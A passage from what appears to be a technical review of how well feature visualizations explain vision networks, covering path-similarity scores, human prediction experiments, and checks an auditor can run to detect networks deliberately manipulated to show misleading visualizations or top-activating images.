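4. Rescale the result so that same-class photographs score 1 and different-class photographs score 0:

score = (v − d) / (s − d)

The similarity measure is Spearman's rank correlation. It ranks the activations in a layer from highest to lowest for each image and compares the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated rankings give about 0, and reversed rankings give −1. For n activations without ties,

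ρ = 1 − 6Σδ² / (n(n² − 1))

where δ is the difference between a unit's two ranks. Only the order counts, so a visualization does not lose points just for producing larger activations than a photograph.

Here is a layer of five units with invented activations, with ranks in parentheses:

| Unit | Cat photo A | Cat photo B | Airplane photo | Cat visualization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 (1) | 6 (2) | 4 (3) | 40 (1) |
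| 2 | 7 (2) | 8 (1) | 3 (4) | 5 (5) |
| 3 | 5 (3) | 3 (4) | 9 (1) | 20 (3) |
| 4 | 3 (4) | 4 (3) | 6 (2) | 30 (2) |
| 5 | 1 (5) | 1 (5) | 2 (5) | 10 (4) |

With five units, the formula becomes ρ = 1 − Σδ²/20. Comparing each image with cat photo A gives Σδ² = 4 for the other cat, 16 for the airplane and 14 for the visualization. The correlations are s = 0.8, d = 0.2 and v = 0.3, so the score is 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. In this layer, the visualization is only slightly more like the cat photo than the airplane is. The real check averages each correlation over many pairs of images.

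### Results on Inception-V1

Inception-V1 has 138 layers and sublayers, the largest with 802,816 activations. Geirhos and colleagues estimated that comparing all the validation photographs of different classes would take about 1,800 years, so they picked 10 of the 1,000 classes at random and made 10 visualizations for each. They left out photographs that the network misclassified. They computed every tenth comparison within a class, every hundredth between classes, and every fifth between visualizations and photographs. With 50 validation photographs per class, that leaves at most about 100 comparisons between visualizations and photographs per class in each layer.

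The score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network. In those layers, the activations from a cat visualization resembled those from cat photographs about as little as the activations from a pizza photograph would. The score rose in the last third.

Sampling the comparisons probably did not cause this result. Geirhos and colleagues got the same result with cosine similarity, which is fast enough that they could compute every comparison for the ten classes. Ten classes are few, but they were chosen at random, so the pattern would be surprising if most of the other classes behaved differently.

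The correlation should rise somewhat in the last few layers whatever happens earlier, because the optimizer increases the activation of a unit in the last layer, and the layers just before it have to produce activations that favor that unit. Geirhos and colleagues also caution that a higher correlation in late layers does not mean the network produced the activations by the same path.

They accept that a good visualization may differ from photographs in low-level features such as edges and colors. They object to differences in the middle layers, where other researchers have described units that respond to parts of objects. If cat photographs have paws in common and the network has a unit for paws, a good cat visualization should activate that unit too.

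### Controls for distribution shift

A reviewer of the paper asked whether visualizations fail the check simply because they are out of distribution (unlike the network's training images). Geirhos and colleagues therefore recomputed the two photograph baselines on ImageNet-V2 and NINCO, which they had also used to test their altered networks. If unfamiliar images in general disrupt a network's activations, then two NINCO photographs of the same class should also produce rather dissimilar activations in the middle layers. The baselines would then fall, and the visualizations would score much higher relative to them.

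In all but the last few layers, photographs of the same class, whether from ImageNet or NINCO, were still much more similar to each other than visualizations were to ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that either distribution shift plays no role or the visualizations are much further from ImageNet than NINCO is.

The controls compare NINCO photographs with other NINCO photographs, so both images in a pair are unfamiliar in the same way. A visualization and a photograph differ in style, texture and layout, and the controls don't test whether those differences alone lower the score. A closer control would compare drawings or paintings of cats with photographs of cats. If drawings also scored near 0 in the early and middle layers, the low scores for visualizations would mainly reflect the check's sensitivity to the medium.

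Even so, distribution shift would explain the low scores without making the visualizations more trustworthy as evidence about photographs.

### What a low score means

Geirhos and colleagues infer from the scores that "feature visualization does not explain how neural networks process natural images". This conclusion seems too strong for several reasons.

The rank correlation compares activations position by position, treating every cell of a channel's grid as a separate value. Suppose a layer has one channel for ears and one for fur, each with a left and a right position. For a photograph, the left and right activations are 9 and 1 for ears and 2 and 6 for fur. Another image has the same patterns with left and right swapped, so its activations are 1 and 9 for ears and 6 and 2 for fur. The correlation between the two images is −1, the lowest possible, even though each channel has the same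 average activation in both.

Photographs of the same class also differ in layout, which lowers the same-class baseline. But photographers tend to put the subject near the middle, while an optimizer can repeat it all over the image. A visualization could therefore contain the right features and still score badly. The grids become coarser toward the end of the network, which may explain part of the late rise. Averaging each channel over its positions before comparing would help show how much layout affects the scores. If they stayed near 0, the case against visualizations would be considerably stronger.

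The check also counts every activation in a layer, whether or not it affects the unit. Most photographs of airplanes contain sky, so units that respond to sky make these photographs more similar to one another. If the "airplane" unit ignores sky, a good visualization should leave the sky out, which would lower its score. The main argument for feature visualization was that it separates causes from things that merely accompany them.

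The same feature of the check lets bad visualizations pass. Geirhos and colleagues imagine training data in which every cow stands on grass, and a unit that responds only to the grass. A visualization showing a realistic cow on grass would pass, although the cow is irrelevant to the unit. They therefore describe passing as necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy visualization. The airplane example suggests that it may not be strictly necessary either. Top activating images always pass because they are photographs, but a reader may still be unable to tell which part of them the unit responds to.

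The scaling amplifies noise in layers where photographs of the same class are hardly more alike than photographs of different classes, because the denominator s − d is tiny there. If s is 0.52 and d is 0.50, an error of 0.01 in v moves the score by 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues dropped the few layers where the gap was below 0.01 and smoothed the curve over seven neighboring layers. This makes the trend easier to see, but the point where the rise begins is only approximate.

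Finally, they tested only last-layer units in Inception-V1, and they say that other networks might give different results. Units in the middle of a network, where people most need visualizations, might also give different results. An optimizer works through fewer layers to reach those units, so their visualizations might follow the usual paths either more or less closely. To test a hidden unit, one could compare its visualization with its top activating images instead of with photographs of a class.

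The scores indicate that a visualization of an Inception-V1 class unit is not a good stand-in for a typical photograph of the class. Someone who fed the visualization through the network to find out which earlier units help recognize the class would probably get the wrong answer for most of the network. These correlations don't establish whether the visualization still shows something that the unit responds to in photographs.

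The check would also be a weak detector of tampering. A "feather" unit with a "donut" visualization should score near 0, but ordinary visualizations also score near 0 through most of the network, so the check could tell the two apart only in the last third.

### Making visualizations more like photographs

Geirhos and colleagues ask anyone proposing a new visualization method to test whether networks process its visualizations as they do photographs. Developers seem to have relied mostly on other measures so far.

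MACO, which Bareeva and colleagues included in their retraining tests, predates the published check. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) noticed that standard visualizations of a vision transformer contain far more high-frequency energy than ImageNet photographs do. MACO fixes the strength of each frequency at its average over a set of photographs and optimizes only the phases, which matter more than strength when people recognize objects. Every image produced during the optimization therefore has a natural mix of coarse and fine detail.

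Fel and colleagues used a plausibility score that comes close to the path similarity check. It measures how far a visualization lies from photographs of its class in the network's intermediate layers, so lower is better:

| Network | Standard method | MACO |
|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 1,815 | 1,473 |
| ViT | 1,817 | 1,097 |
| ResNetV2 | 1,837 | 1,248 |

MACO's images are clearly closer to photographs. But the scores lack the two photograph baselines used in the path similarity check, so we cannot tell whether a score of 1,248 is near what another photograph of the same class would get or near what a photograph of something else would get.

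When Fel and colleagues removed the random crops and noise from MACO, the class unit's activation on FlexiViT rose from 5.05 to 11.7, but the plausibility score got worse. They warn that a realistic image does not necessarily explain the network, and that a visualization may have to depart from natural image statistics to reveal a spurious feature.

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) stopped maximizing the activation and instead looked for an image whose activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as those of real images. For a class unit, these real images are 50 random photographs of the class. For a hidden unit, they are the 50 patches of photographs that activate it most.

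The optimizer matches activations separately in each channel. Suppose a channel has four positions, and two reference photographs give the activations (0, 8, 1, 0) and (6, 0, 0, 3). Sorting them gives (0, 0, 1, 8) and (0, 0, 3, 6), with an average of (0, 0, 2, 7). The optimizer then adjusts the image until its sorted activations are close to that list. An image that gives (0, 7, 2, 0) matches perfectly. An image that repeats a pattern everywhere and gives (5, 4, 5, 6) has a mean squared error of 12.75. Repetition therefore increases the error unless the photographs also have it, but the error doesn't depend on where a feature appears.

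For hidden units, Görgün and colleagues also multiply each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much that activation contributed to the unit under study. Without these scores, the visualization of a unit that detects beaks might be full of grass, because birds often stand on grass. The path similarity check has the same weakness, as the airplane example shows, and could use relevance scores too.

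The resulting pictures are much easier to recognize. The table gives the share of ResNet-50 class visualizations that ResNet-50 itself, and separately CLIP, assigned to the right class:

| Images | ResNet-50 (%) | CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 21.30 | 6.73 |
| MACO | 29.43 | 12.87 |
| DeepInversion | 100.00 | 29.90 |
| VITAL | 99.90 | 66.62 |
| Photographs | not given | 69.11 |

DeepInversion is an earlier method that also uses feature statistics. The Fourier method here differs slightly from the 2017 version because Görgün and colleagues used MACO's crops and noise instead of the usual shifts, scalings and rotations. It may also have been poorly optimized, because on 90 hidden units its images usually produced lower activations than the units' top photographs did. Borowski and colleagues had found that optimized images produced much higher activations than photographs in Inception-V1.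 The gap between VITAL and a well-tuned older method could therefore be smaller than in the table, though CLIP's results are strong evidence that VITAL's pictures are more recognizable.

### Testing a method that matches activations

Görgün and colleagues do not report the path similarity check, but they did compare visualizations with photographs in the network's second-to-last layer. There, VITAL's images of five dog breeds fell in the middle of the correct clusters. This comparison does not show what happens in earlier layers, where ordinary visualizations did worst.

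VITAL would probably score well on the check because it optimizes for something similar. A high score would not be guaranteed, since the check, unlike VITAL, takes positions into account. But it would be less informative than a high score for a method that does not optimize for something similar.

One remedy is to match only some layers and run the check on the rest. Görgün and colleagues found that matching only the first and last of five blocks in ResNet-50 was enough for high-quality images, although they used all five for their main results. A version that matched only those two blocks could be checked on the other three. Another remedy is to add a different kind of test. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) does this for feature attribution, where some methods constrain the network's internal activations to stay close to their normal values. It measures how close the activations stay,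 but relies on a separately built intervention to show that the result depends on the right parts of the computation.

A more serious problem with VITAL's pictures of class units is that, in the main experiments, the loss has no term for the class unit itself. It depends on the reference photographs, the earlier layers and some mild smoothing. In the cow-on-grass case, VITAL would produce a picture of a cow on grass from photographs of cows on grass, even though the unit responds only to the grass. The picture would score well on the path similarity check but mislead the reader. For the same reason, a fooling circuit in the last layer would not change VITAL's picture, but neither would most other changes to that unit.

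An experiment by Görgün and colleagues fits this worry, because changing the reference images altered the pictures in ways that ResNet-50's classifications did not reflect. When they contaminated the reference set with 20 images from other classes, the share of pictures that CLIP recognized fell from 66.62 to 47.30 percent, but ResNet-50 still assigned 99.93 percent of the pictures to the intended class.

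Relevance scores take the unit into account again. When Görgün and colleagues applied them to the "agaric" class, only the mushroom's cap and the color of its spore print remained. They describe a trade-off between making pictures understandable to people and keeping them faithful to the network's reasoning, and they left relevance scores out of their main class visualizations.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, keep the unit in the objective and treat the same trade-off mathematically. Instead of one best image, they sample from a distribution

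q(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z

where p is the distribution of natural images, s(x) is the activation, β sets how much the activation counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 1, an image with an activation of 3 becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely relative to an image with an activation of 1. Among all distributions with the same average activation, this one stays closest to natural images, by a standard measure called the KL divergence. At moderate β, samples from it should do well in the path similarity check, because they would be nearly natural images. But Zhou and colleagues need a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to draw the samples. This brings back the old difficulty of telling the generator's contribution from that of the network under study.

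Starting from a photograph is another way to stay close to natural images. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) takes only about 3 to 10 steps from a photograph, following a modified gradient that keeps weak contributions the ordinary gradient drops. With "ostrich" as the target, necks and beaks appear in photographs that contain no ostrich. Any path similarity score for such an image would need careful interpretation, because most of the image is still the original photograph. A more useful test would compare the middle-layer activations before and after the change, to see whether the added ostrich features move them closer to those for photographs of ostriches.

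Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged their visualizations of Stable Diffusion by eye, on the grounds that there is no accepted metric for human interpretability. The path similarity check does not measure interpretability either, but it could be applied to their visualizations without known classes. They had already collected the dataset examples that most activate each feature, and the check could use these in place of photographs of the same class.

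## Testing whether people can predict a unit from its visualization

In the theory, a decoder can be a person who looks at a feature visualization and guesses how the unit will respond to a photograph. Since 2020, researchers have measured how often people guess correctly for unmanipulated networks.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski and colleagues ran the first such test on units in the middle layers of Inception-V1. Participants saw reference images that strongly activate a channel and, in most versions of the test, others that activate it very weakly. The reference images were either all feature visualizations or all photographs. Participants then chose which of two new photographs activates the channel more, a task where guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

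| Experiment | Participants | Channels | Correct with visualizations (%) | Correct with photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, nine strong and nine weak references | 10 | 45 | 82 ± 4 | 92 ± 2 |
| Second, nine strong and nine weak references | 23 | 80 | 72 ± 4 | 91 ± 3 |
| Second, one strong reference | 23 | 80 | 65 ± 5 | 73 ± 4 |

People with no reference images did little better than chance, so the visualizations clearly helped. To estimate how much, suppose that participants either knew the answer or flipped a coin. A score of 82 percent then means they knew the answer in 64 percent of trials and guessed correctly in half of the rest. A score of 72 percent means they knew it in 44 percent of trials, and a score of 65 percent means they knew it in 30 percent. Readers often see just one visualization of a unit, so the last case may be closest to their situation.

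Familiarity with image networks made no significant difference. Neither did choosing channels whose visualizations looked especially clear.

Borowski and colleagues meant photographs to be a simple baseline and were surprised by their success. They argue, reasonably, that photographs are fair references even though the test images are also photographs, because the purpose of an explanation is to show how units behave on natural inputs.

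The choice of test photographs made the task much easier than predicting a unit's response in general. For each channel, Borowski and colleagues ranked 50,000 photographs by activation. They took the weakly activating test photograph from the bottom 20 and the strongly activating one from around 100th from the top, so participants never had to judge an ordinary photograph. They wanted to measure the best performance people could achieve, and they warn that the results may not hold for less extreme photographs.

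Participants can also find the right answer by elimination. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task with photographs as references, but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about what a unit detects. Participants still chose correctly in 60.0 percent of trials for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for a vision transformer, presumably because they could rule out the test photograph that looked like the weakly activating references. Nobody seems to have run this control with visualizations, so it is unclear how much elimination raised the scores of 82 and 72 percent.

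### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether visualizations help people distinguish what causes a unit to activate from what merely accompanies the cause. They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel of Inception-V1 and made two copies, each with a square patch in a different place. In one copy the patch lowered the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the channel more. For example, someone who knows that a channel responds to a dog's face and not to the grass should pick the copy in which the face is visible.

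Fifty crowd workers took part in each condition, and the two lead authors also did the whole task themselves:

| Reference images | Crowd workers (% correct) | Lead authors (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Visualizations | 67 ± 4 | 69 ± 5 |
| Photographs | 67 ± 3 | 73 ± 3 |
| Both kinds | 67 ± 3 | 68 ± 4 |
| Photographs blurred except for the key patch | 66 ± 3 | 70 ± 4 |
| None | 60 ± 3 | 62 ± 3 |

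Seeing the visualizations raised the crowd workers' accuracy by only seven percentage points over seeing no reference images. Much of the rest of their accuracy requires no knowledge of the unit, since always picking the copy in which the most prominent object stays visible gives 63 percent, and so does picking the copy whose patch covers the plainest area. The people who designed the task did only slightly better than the workers, so lack of effort doesn't explain the low scores.

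Photographs helped people more than visualizations did when they chose between two different photographs, a result that Zimmermann and colleagues replicated online. The two kinds of reference helped equally when people judged covered photographs, although Geirhos and colleagues cite this study and the earlier one as finding that photographs help more. Equal performance is still a poor result for visualizations, because they are supposed to be better than photographs at separating what activates a unit from what merely accompanies it. But the test may be too blunt to detect a small advantage, because a square of fixed size often covers only part of the important feature. People tended to do better when the two covered copies differed more in activation.

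Later tests suggest that the choice of visualization method matters. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a test with 174 participants and units from the output layer, in which both the visualization condition and the network significantly affected how often people were right. Görgün and colleagues tested 42 people on ResNet-50. For nine units inside the network, people were right 87 percent of the time with the standard method, 89 percent with MACO and 95 percent with VITAL. These scores are far above the 67 percent from 2021, but without a score for people who saw no visualization, we can't tell how much the visualizations helped. The percentages are also consistent with 126 answers per method, which would mean VITAL led the standard method by only ten answers.

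### Photographs that activate a unit less strongly

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected answers from more than 1,900 people about 767 units in nine networks. They mostly used the same task as Borowski and colleagues, with extreme test photographs, but for two of the networks they replaced these with photographs from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Such photographs still activate the unit more strongly than 99% of photographs do.

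This small change reduced accuracy with visualizations nearly to chance. Accuracy with photographs as references also fell steeply. A visualization may therefore help someone recognize the few photographs that activate a unit most, but be almost useless for photographs ranked only slightly lower.

The harder task might be unfair if photographs at the 99th percentile activate the unit for a different reason than those at the very top. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the activations taper off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top, and take this as a sign that the unit is doing the same thing in both ranges. This is weak evidence, because activations with several causes can also form a smooth distribution. But the objection does little to defend feature visualization, because if other causes activate the unit just below the top, the visualization has failed to show them.

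People were also poor judges of when a visualization had helped them. Confident answers were correct more often than unconfident ones for almost all the networks when the references were photographs, but for at most two networks when they were visualizations.

### Larger and newer networks

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues found that none of the networks they tested was easier to interpret than Inception-V1, which was then almost a decade old. They had hoped that larger networks trained on more data would be easier to understand. People who relied on visualizations tended to do worse on networks that classified more accurately. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 had significantly more helpful visualizations than the ordinary version, but photographs still helped far more. The comparison of visualizations left out vision transformers, which had no generally accepted visualization method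 at the time.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program. It uses a measure of how similar two images look to people, and compares each test photograph with the strongly and weakly activating references:

Δ(q) = (average similarity of q to the strong references) − (average similarity of q to the weak references)

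The program's estimated probability of choosing correctly increases with how much greater Δ is for the correct photograph than for the other one. A unit's score is the average of this probability over 20 trials. With photographs as references, the scores correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy on the same units, close to the limit of about 0.82 set by noise in the human data. The program also correctly predicted which units 236 new participants would find easy or hard. It needs no information about how the network works, so people may be solving the task mostly by matching appearances.

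Running the program on more than 70 million units in 835 networks confirmed that networks with higher accuracy tend to have less interpretable units.

Colin and colleagues published the most recent human study in May 2026, with 377 participants and six vision transformers. They tested sparse-autoencoder features instead of single units, and asked people to click where in a new photograph a feature would be active. On a scale where chance is 50, people's clicks scored 86 for a transformer trained on labeled photographs, and between 71 and 80 for four foundation models of similar size, which learn from broader data or without labels. Participants saw a MACO visualization together with nine photographs and maps of where the feature was active in them, so we can't tell from the scores how much the visualization helped. When other participants described the features in words, they were most confident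 about those of DINOv2, the model with the lowest clicking score.

### Which units are easier to predict

Accuracy varies widely between units, which an average score doesn't show. In the 2021 study, people did well on a few channels, only slightly better than chance on most, and clearly worse than chance on one.

Geirhos and colleagues examined whether the simplicity of a unit's function could explain how well people predict the unit from its visualization. Their theory suggests that simpler functions should be easier to interpret, and a linear function is especially simple because its gradient is the same everywhere. They used 84 Inception-V1 units for which the 2023 study had measured how well people did with visualizations. For each unit, they started from 20 photographs that strongly activate it, ran feature visualization for 512 steps, and measured the angle between the gradients at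 successive steps, which would be zero for a linear unit.

Units whose gradients changed direction less in the first few steps of optimization were easier for people to predict (Spearman correlation −0.36, p = 0.001). Including later steps weakened the correlation. Human accuracy was not correlated with a global measure, the distance between the optimizer's path and a straight line from its first image to its last (correlation 0.02, p = 0.86).

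Geirhos and colleagues call the result very preliminary evidence, which seems right. A correlation of −0.36 leaves most of the variation between units unexplained, and they tested many path lengths and two measures, which makes it easier to find one strong result by chance. If the link is real, it may depend on how the unit behaves near photographs, because the early steps are closest to the starting photograph. An auditor couldn't yet use the correlation to decide which visualizations to trust.

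### Why the theorem allows correct predictions

These results do not contradict the theorem that no decoder can reliably predict which extreme an activation is closer to. The theorem covers every function a network could compute, while the experiments sample units from trained networks. A decoder can work for many of those units without being guaranteed to work for others.

Suppose a reader always chooses the photograph that looks more like the visualization. For an ordinary "feather" unit, the visualization shows feathers, so the reader correctly picks the photograph of feathers. Geirhos and colleagues built a unit that responds to feathers but whose visualization shows a donut, and for that unit the reader wrongly picks the photograph of a donut. The automated score can help tell the two kinds of unit apart because it estimates how well matching by appearance works for each unit. But calculating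 the score requires photographs whose activations are already known, so the network still has to be run.

The experiments also tested a much weaker kind of prediction than the one in the theorem. Participants only had to put two photographs in order, usually from opposite ends of the unit's range. The theory's functions f₁ and f₂ have the same values near their minimum and maximum and differ only in between. Someone tested only near the extremes could get every answer right for both functions without being able to tell them apart.

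In an unmodified network, a visualization helps people predict which photographs will activate a unit most strongly, though top activating photographs usually help more. The results do not support using a visualization to describe the unit's whole behavior, because it barely helped people even with photographs at the 99th percentile of activation. People's accuracy on ordinary networks is not evidence that visualizations are reliable for a network that someone may have altered.

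## Checking a visualization against other evidence

An auditor who has the whole network doesn't have to rely on the visualization, because they can also inspect the network's parts and run photographs through it. The easiest check, and a sensible first one, is to look for parts that should not be there.

### Comparing the architecture with the published one

A published architecture specifies the type and size of every layer, so an auditor can list a network's layers and look for extras. This would expose both constructions that add parts. The silent units in ResNet-50 need a second set of 512 filters, each covering 3 by 3 positions in 512 channels, which adds about 2.4 million weights to the usual total of about 25.6 million. The filter that stores a painting has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 weights for a single unit. The fooling circuit's classifier has only about 28,000 weights, but an exact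 count would still reveal it.

Retraining adds no parts to a network, so an auditor can't detect it by inspecting the architecture. If a company says that it uses publicly available weights, the auditor can detect any retraining by comparing the network's weights with the published ones. But a network that the company designed and trained itself may have no published version to compare it with, in which case the auditor has to ask what each part is for.

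### Looking at the photographs that activate the unit most

Bareeva and colleagues propose checking a unit's top activating images as a simple way to detect their own manipulation. Their retraining tries to keep activations on photographs the same, so the photographs that activate the unit most should still show the original concept. If they don't, the unit has probably lost its original function.

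In their case study, they built a classifier that decides whether a photograph contains a weapon, and deliberately trained it to label assault rifles as harmless. It misclassified every assault rifle in the test but recognized 99.3 percent of other weapons. An auditor who visualizes the network's features and traces which of them drive each decision would see that a feature visualized as a rifle pushes the decision toward "non-weapon", which reveals the fault. After retraining, the same feature's visualization shows a gentoo penguin, which would not look suspicious as evidence against a weapon.

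The photographs still revealed what the feature responded to. Bareeva and colleagues ranked the ImageNet validation set, plus 40 extra photographs of assault rifles and 40 of gentoo penguins, by activation, and no gentoo penguin appeared among the feature's top 100 images. For the "wolf spider" unit, a Dalmatian ranked first, but no other Dalmatian appeared in the top 100. Apart from that Dalmatian, the nine most activating images in both cases still showed the same concept as before.

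The Jaccard similarity of the top 100 images before and after retraining gives the number that stayed the same. If the two lists share s images, they contain 200 − s different images in total, so

J = s / (200 − s), and therefore s = 200J / (1 + J)

The rifle feature's similarity of 0.84 gives s = 168/1.84, or about 91 shared images, and the spider unit's 0.56 gives 112/1.56, or about 72. The spider unit's turnover may be less serious than it looks, because the validation set has only 50 photographs of each class. At least half of the unit's top 100 images must therefore show something other than a wolf spider, and much of the change could be among those weaker matches.

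These comparisons require the original network, which an auditor usually lacks. The auditor must instead compare the visualization with the altered network's own top images. The mismatch is obvious when the visualization shows a penguin and the top images show rifles, but it would be harder to judge for a hidden unit with a vaguer visualization. Ordinary units can also look mismatched. For example, a fur detector's visualization can look like the tops of dogs' heads. A mismatch is a good reason to distrust the visualization, but it doesn't prove that someone tampered with the network. Bareeva and colleagues did not measure how often people who see only the altered network notice the problem. They also warn that the method relies on labeled test data and may work less well on unfamiliar kinds of images.

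### Sampling the rest of the range

A few top-ranked images may not be enough to identify the concept a unit represents. In further tests, Bareeva and colleagues found that retraining could substantially change which images ranked highest, but sampling more broadly from the top of the ranking often recovered the original concept.

Some researchers who study language models routinely look beyond a feature's few strongest activations. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes storing the 1,000 strongest activations of each feature and drawing 15 at random. A single planted image at the top would appear in such a sample 1.5 percent of the time. But the number of top activations to draw from has to suit the unit. The top 1,000 of 50,000 validation photographs can contain at most 50 wolf spiders, so a random 15 would mostly show other things even if the unit detected wolf spiders perfectly.

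People who used visualizations did little better than chance on photographs at the 99th percentile, which is about the 500th out of 50,000. So an auditor could also check a few photographs from around that rank, a few from the middle and a few from the bottom.

*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) describes neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys by the images that activate them most and least. Many of these neurons fire steadily by default, and particular features suppress them. The study finds both sets of images by running 1.2 million ImageNet images through a computer model of each neuron. It first gives all images the same overall contrast within the neuron's receptive field, so that faint images don't rank lowest merely for being faint. In an artificial network, the lowest-ranked images may be less useful if activations are measured after negative values are set to zero, because many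 photographs then tie at zero. The values before this cutoff would still separate them.

### Checking the activation and varying the search

Another quick check is to divide the visualization's activation by the highest activation any photograph produces. A ratio well above 1 means the visualization activates the unit beyond the range observed with photographs. Silent units usually have such a ratio, but so do ordinary units in Inception-V1. A high ratio is therefore a reason for caution but weak evidence of tampering.

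A ratio below 1 is odder, because the search for a maximum has found an image that activates the unit less than a photograph does. The cause is often a poorly tuned optimizer, but a painting stored in a filter might produce the same result. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that filter's output can't exceed 3, and a class unit may well respond more strongly than that to its best photographs. Nobody seems to have tried using such a ratio as a test.

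Auditors can also start the search somewhere else or use another visualization method. The results so far are discouraging, even though the deceiver in the scenario that Geirhos and colleagues consider controls the network but not the auditor's settings or random starting point. Silent units still worked when the search started from a photograph, and the fooling circuit's classifier still worked when the search used no random transformations. When Bareeva and colleagues used MACO on their retrained vision transformer, they got what looked like tiled copies of the false picture, probably because MACO crops and enlarges a small part of the image at every step.

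Nobody has tried the more promising variations. Gradient Slingshots relies on a predictable starting point, so a search that begins far from the usual noise might miss the altered region. A fooling circuit might also behave strangely if the search began from a photograph. If different searches produce incompatible pictures, at least some of the pictures are misleading. Agreement is weaker evidence, because methods that climb the same gradient from similar noise can all go wrong together.

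### Predicting new responses

The most informative check is to test the hypothesis that the visualization suggests. The auditor writes down the hypothesis, such as "this unit detects penguins", then collects photographs with and without penguins and measures whether the unit's activation separates the two groups. The auditor should choose the photographs by their content, not by how strongly they activate the unit, and should exclude any used to form the hypothesis.

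Bareeva and colleagues measured this for the rifle feature, though for another purpose. After retraining, its AUROC was still 1.00 for assault rifles but only 0.62 for gentoo penguins. An auditor who tested the penguin hypothesis suggested by the visualization would have had to reject it. The same test should expose a fooling circuit or a silent unit, because both leave the responses to photographs almost or entirely unchanged.

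The table summarizes how the checks perform against three constructions. "Tested" means someone has run the check or measured the quantity it depends on, and "inferred" means the result follows from how the construction works.

| Check | Fooling circuit | Silent units | Gradient Slingshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Exposed (inferred) | Exposed (inferred) | Missed (inferred) |
| Top activating images | Exposed (inferred) | Exposed (inferred) | Exposed in two cases (tested) |
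| Activation compared with photographs | Unclear | High, but also in ordinary units (inferred) | Unclear |
| Different start | Unclear | Missed when starting from a photograph (tested) | Unclear |
| Different method | Missed without random transformations (tested) | Unclear | Missed with MACO (tested) |
| Predicting new responses | Exposed (inferred) | Exposed (inferred) | Exposed in one case (tested) |

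### When the top images mislead

Someone who can retrain a network can choose which photographs activate its channels most, although photographs are harder to fake than synthetic pictures. Nanfack and colleagues did this to AlexNet in two ways, and accuracy never fell by more than half a percentage point. In one, they lowered each channel's response to its ten most activating training images. In the other, they raised every channel's response to 100 photographs of goldfish, across a whole layer at once.

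Goldfish then made up some or all of the top ten images of many channels. Other photographs that shared traits with goldfish rose too. When Nanfack and colleagues lowered the original top images, they found the same kind of change in photographs that the retraining had not used. The network had therefore not just memorized a few images, and an auditor couldn't avoid the problem by ranking new photographs.

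Besides Kendall's rank correlation, which covers all the photographs, they used a measure called CLIP-δ, which looks only at the top images and uses CLIP to judge how similar they are in content:

CLIP-δ = (a − b) / c

The score is (a − b)/c, where a is the average similarity of the original top images to one another, b is their average similarity to the new top images, and c is their average similarity to the original top images of other channels. If a is 0.80, b is 0.65 and c is 0.60, the score is 0.15/0.60 = 0.25. The score would be 0 if the new images were as similar to the original ones as the original ones were to one another.

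| Network and layer | Change | CLIP-δ | Rank correlation | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet conv1 | Original top images lowered | 0.043 | 0.682 | 56.1 |
| AlexNet conv5 | Original top images lowered | 0.249 | 0.530 | 56.2 |
| AlexNet conv5 | Goldfish raised | 0.150 | 0.654 | 56.3 |
| EfficientNet layer 7 | Original top images lowered | 0.262 | 0.503 | 77.5 |

The first layer was hardest to change, perhaps because later layers depend on the edges and colors it detects. In conv5, a rank correlation of 0.654 means that a typical channel still puts about 83 percent of pairs of photographs in their original order. Most of its behavior is therefore unchanged, but its top ten images make it look like a goldfish detector. The goldfish do activate the channel most, but they mislead a reader who takes ten images to represent the whole ranking.

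In a demonstration with labeled photographs of people, Nanfack and colleagues retrained 200 units in AlexNet's second-to-last layer to respond more similarly to men and women. For one unit, the gender balance of the 30 images that activated it most almost doubled. But the network's decisions barely changed. The gap between how often it recognized male and female baseball players went from 77 to 73 percentage points. A regulator who judged fairness by the top images would have overestimated how much fairer the network had become.

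The synthetic visualizations stayed largely the same. One channel's visualization still suggested cats when most of its top images were goldfish. This complicates the earlier advice, because with Gradient Slingshots the photographs were right and the visualization was wrong, whereas here the visualization is closer to the channel's original behavior. An auditor can't tell which one to believe just from seeing that they disagree. Photographs from further down the ranking can help, because both kinds of retraining leave much of the order intact. ProxPulse is a worse case, since it is designed to change the visualizations and the top images together.

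### Whether the feature has moved

Retraining might satisfy its goal by shuffling channels. If channel 5 takes over what channel 12 used to detect and the reverse, both sets of top images change completely, but the layer as a whole does what it did before. An auditor who looked at every channel would still find every feature. Nanfack and colleagues call this the whack-a-mole problem and test for it with a ratio:

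W = (highest correlation between the channel's old ranking and any other channel's new ranking) / (highest correlation between the channel's old ranking and any other channel's old ranking)

The denominator corrects for channels that resembled each other from the start. Suppose a channel's nearest neighbor originally had a correlation of 0.2 with it. If another channel now has a correlation of 0.9 with the old ranking, W is 4.5 and the feature has probably moved to that channel. If W is near or below 1, no other channel matches the old ranking much better than the nearest neighbor originally did.

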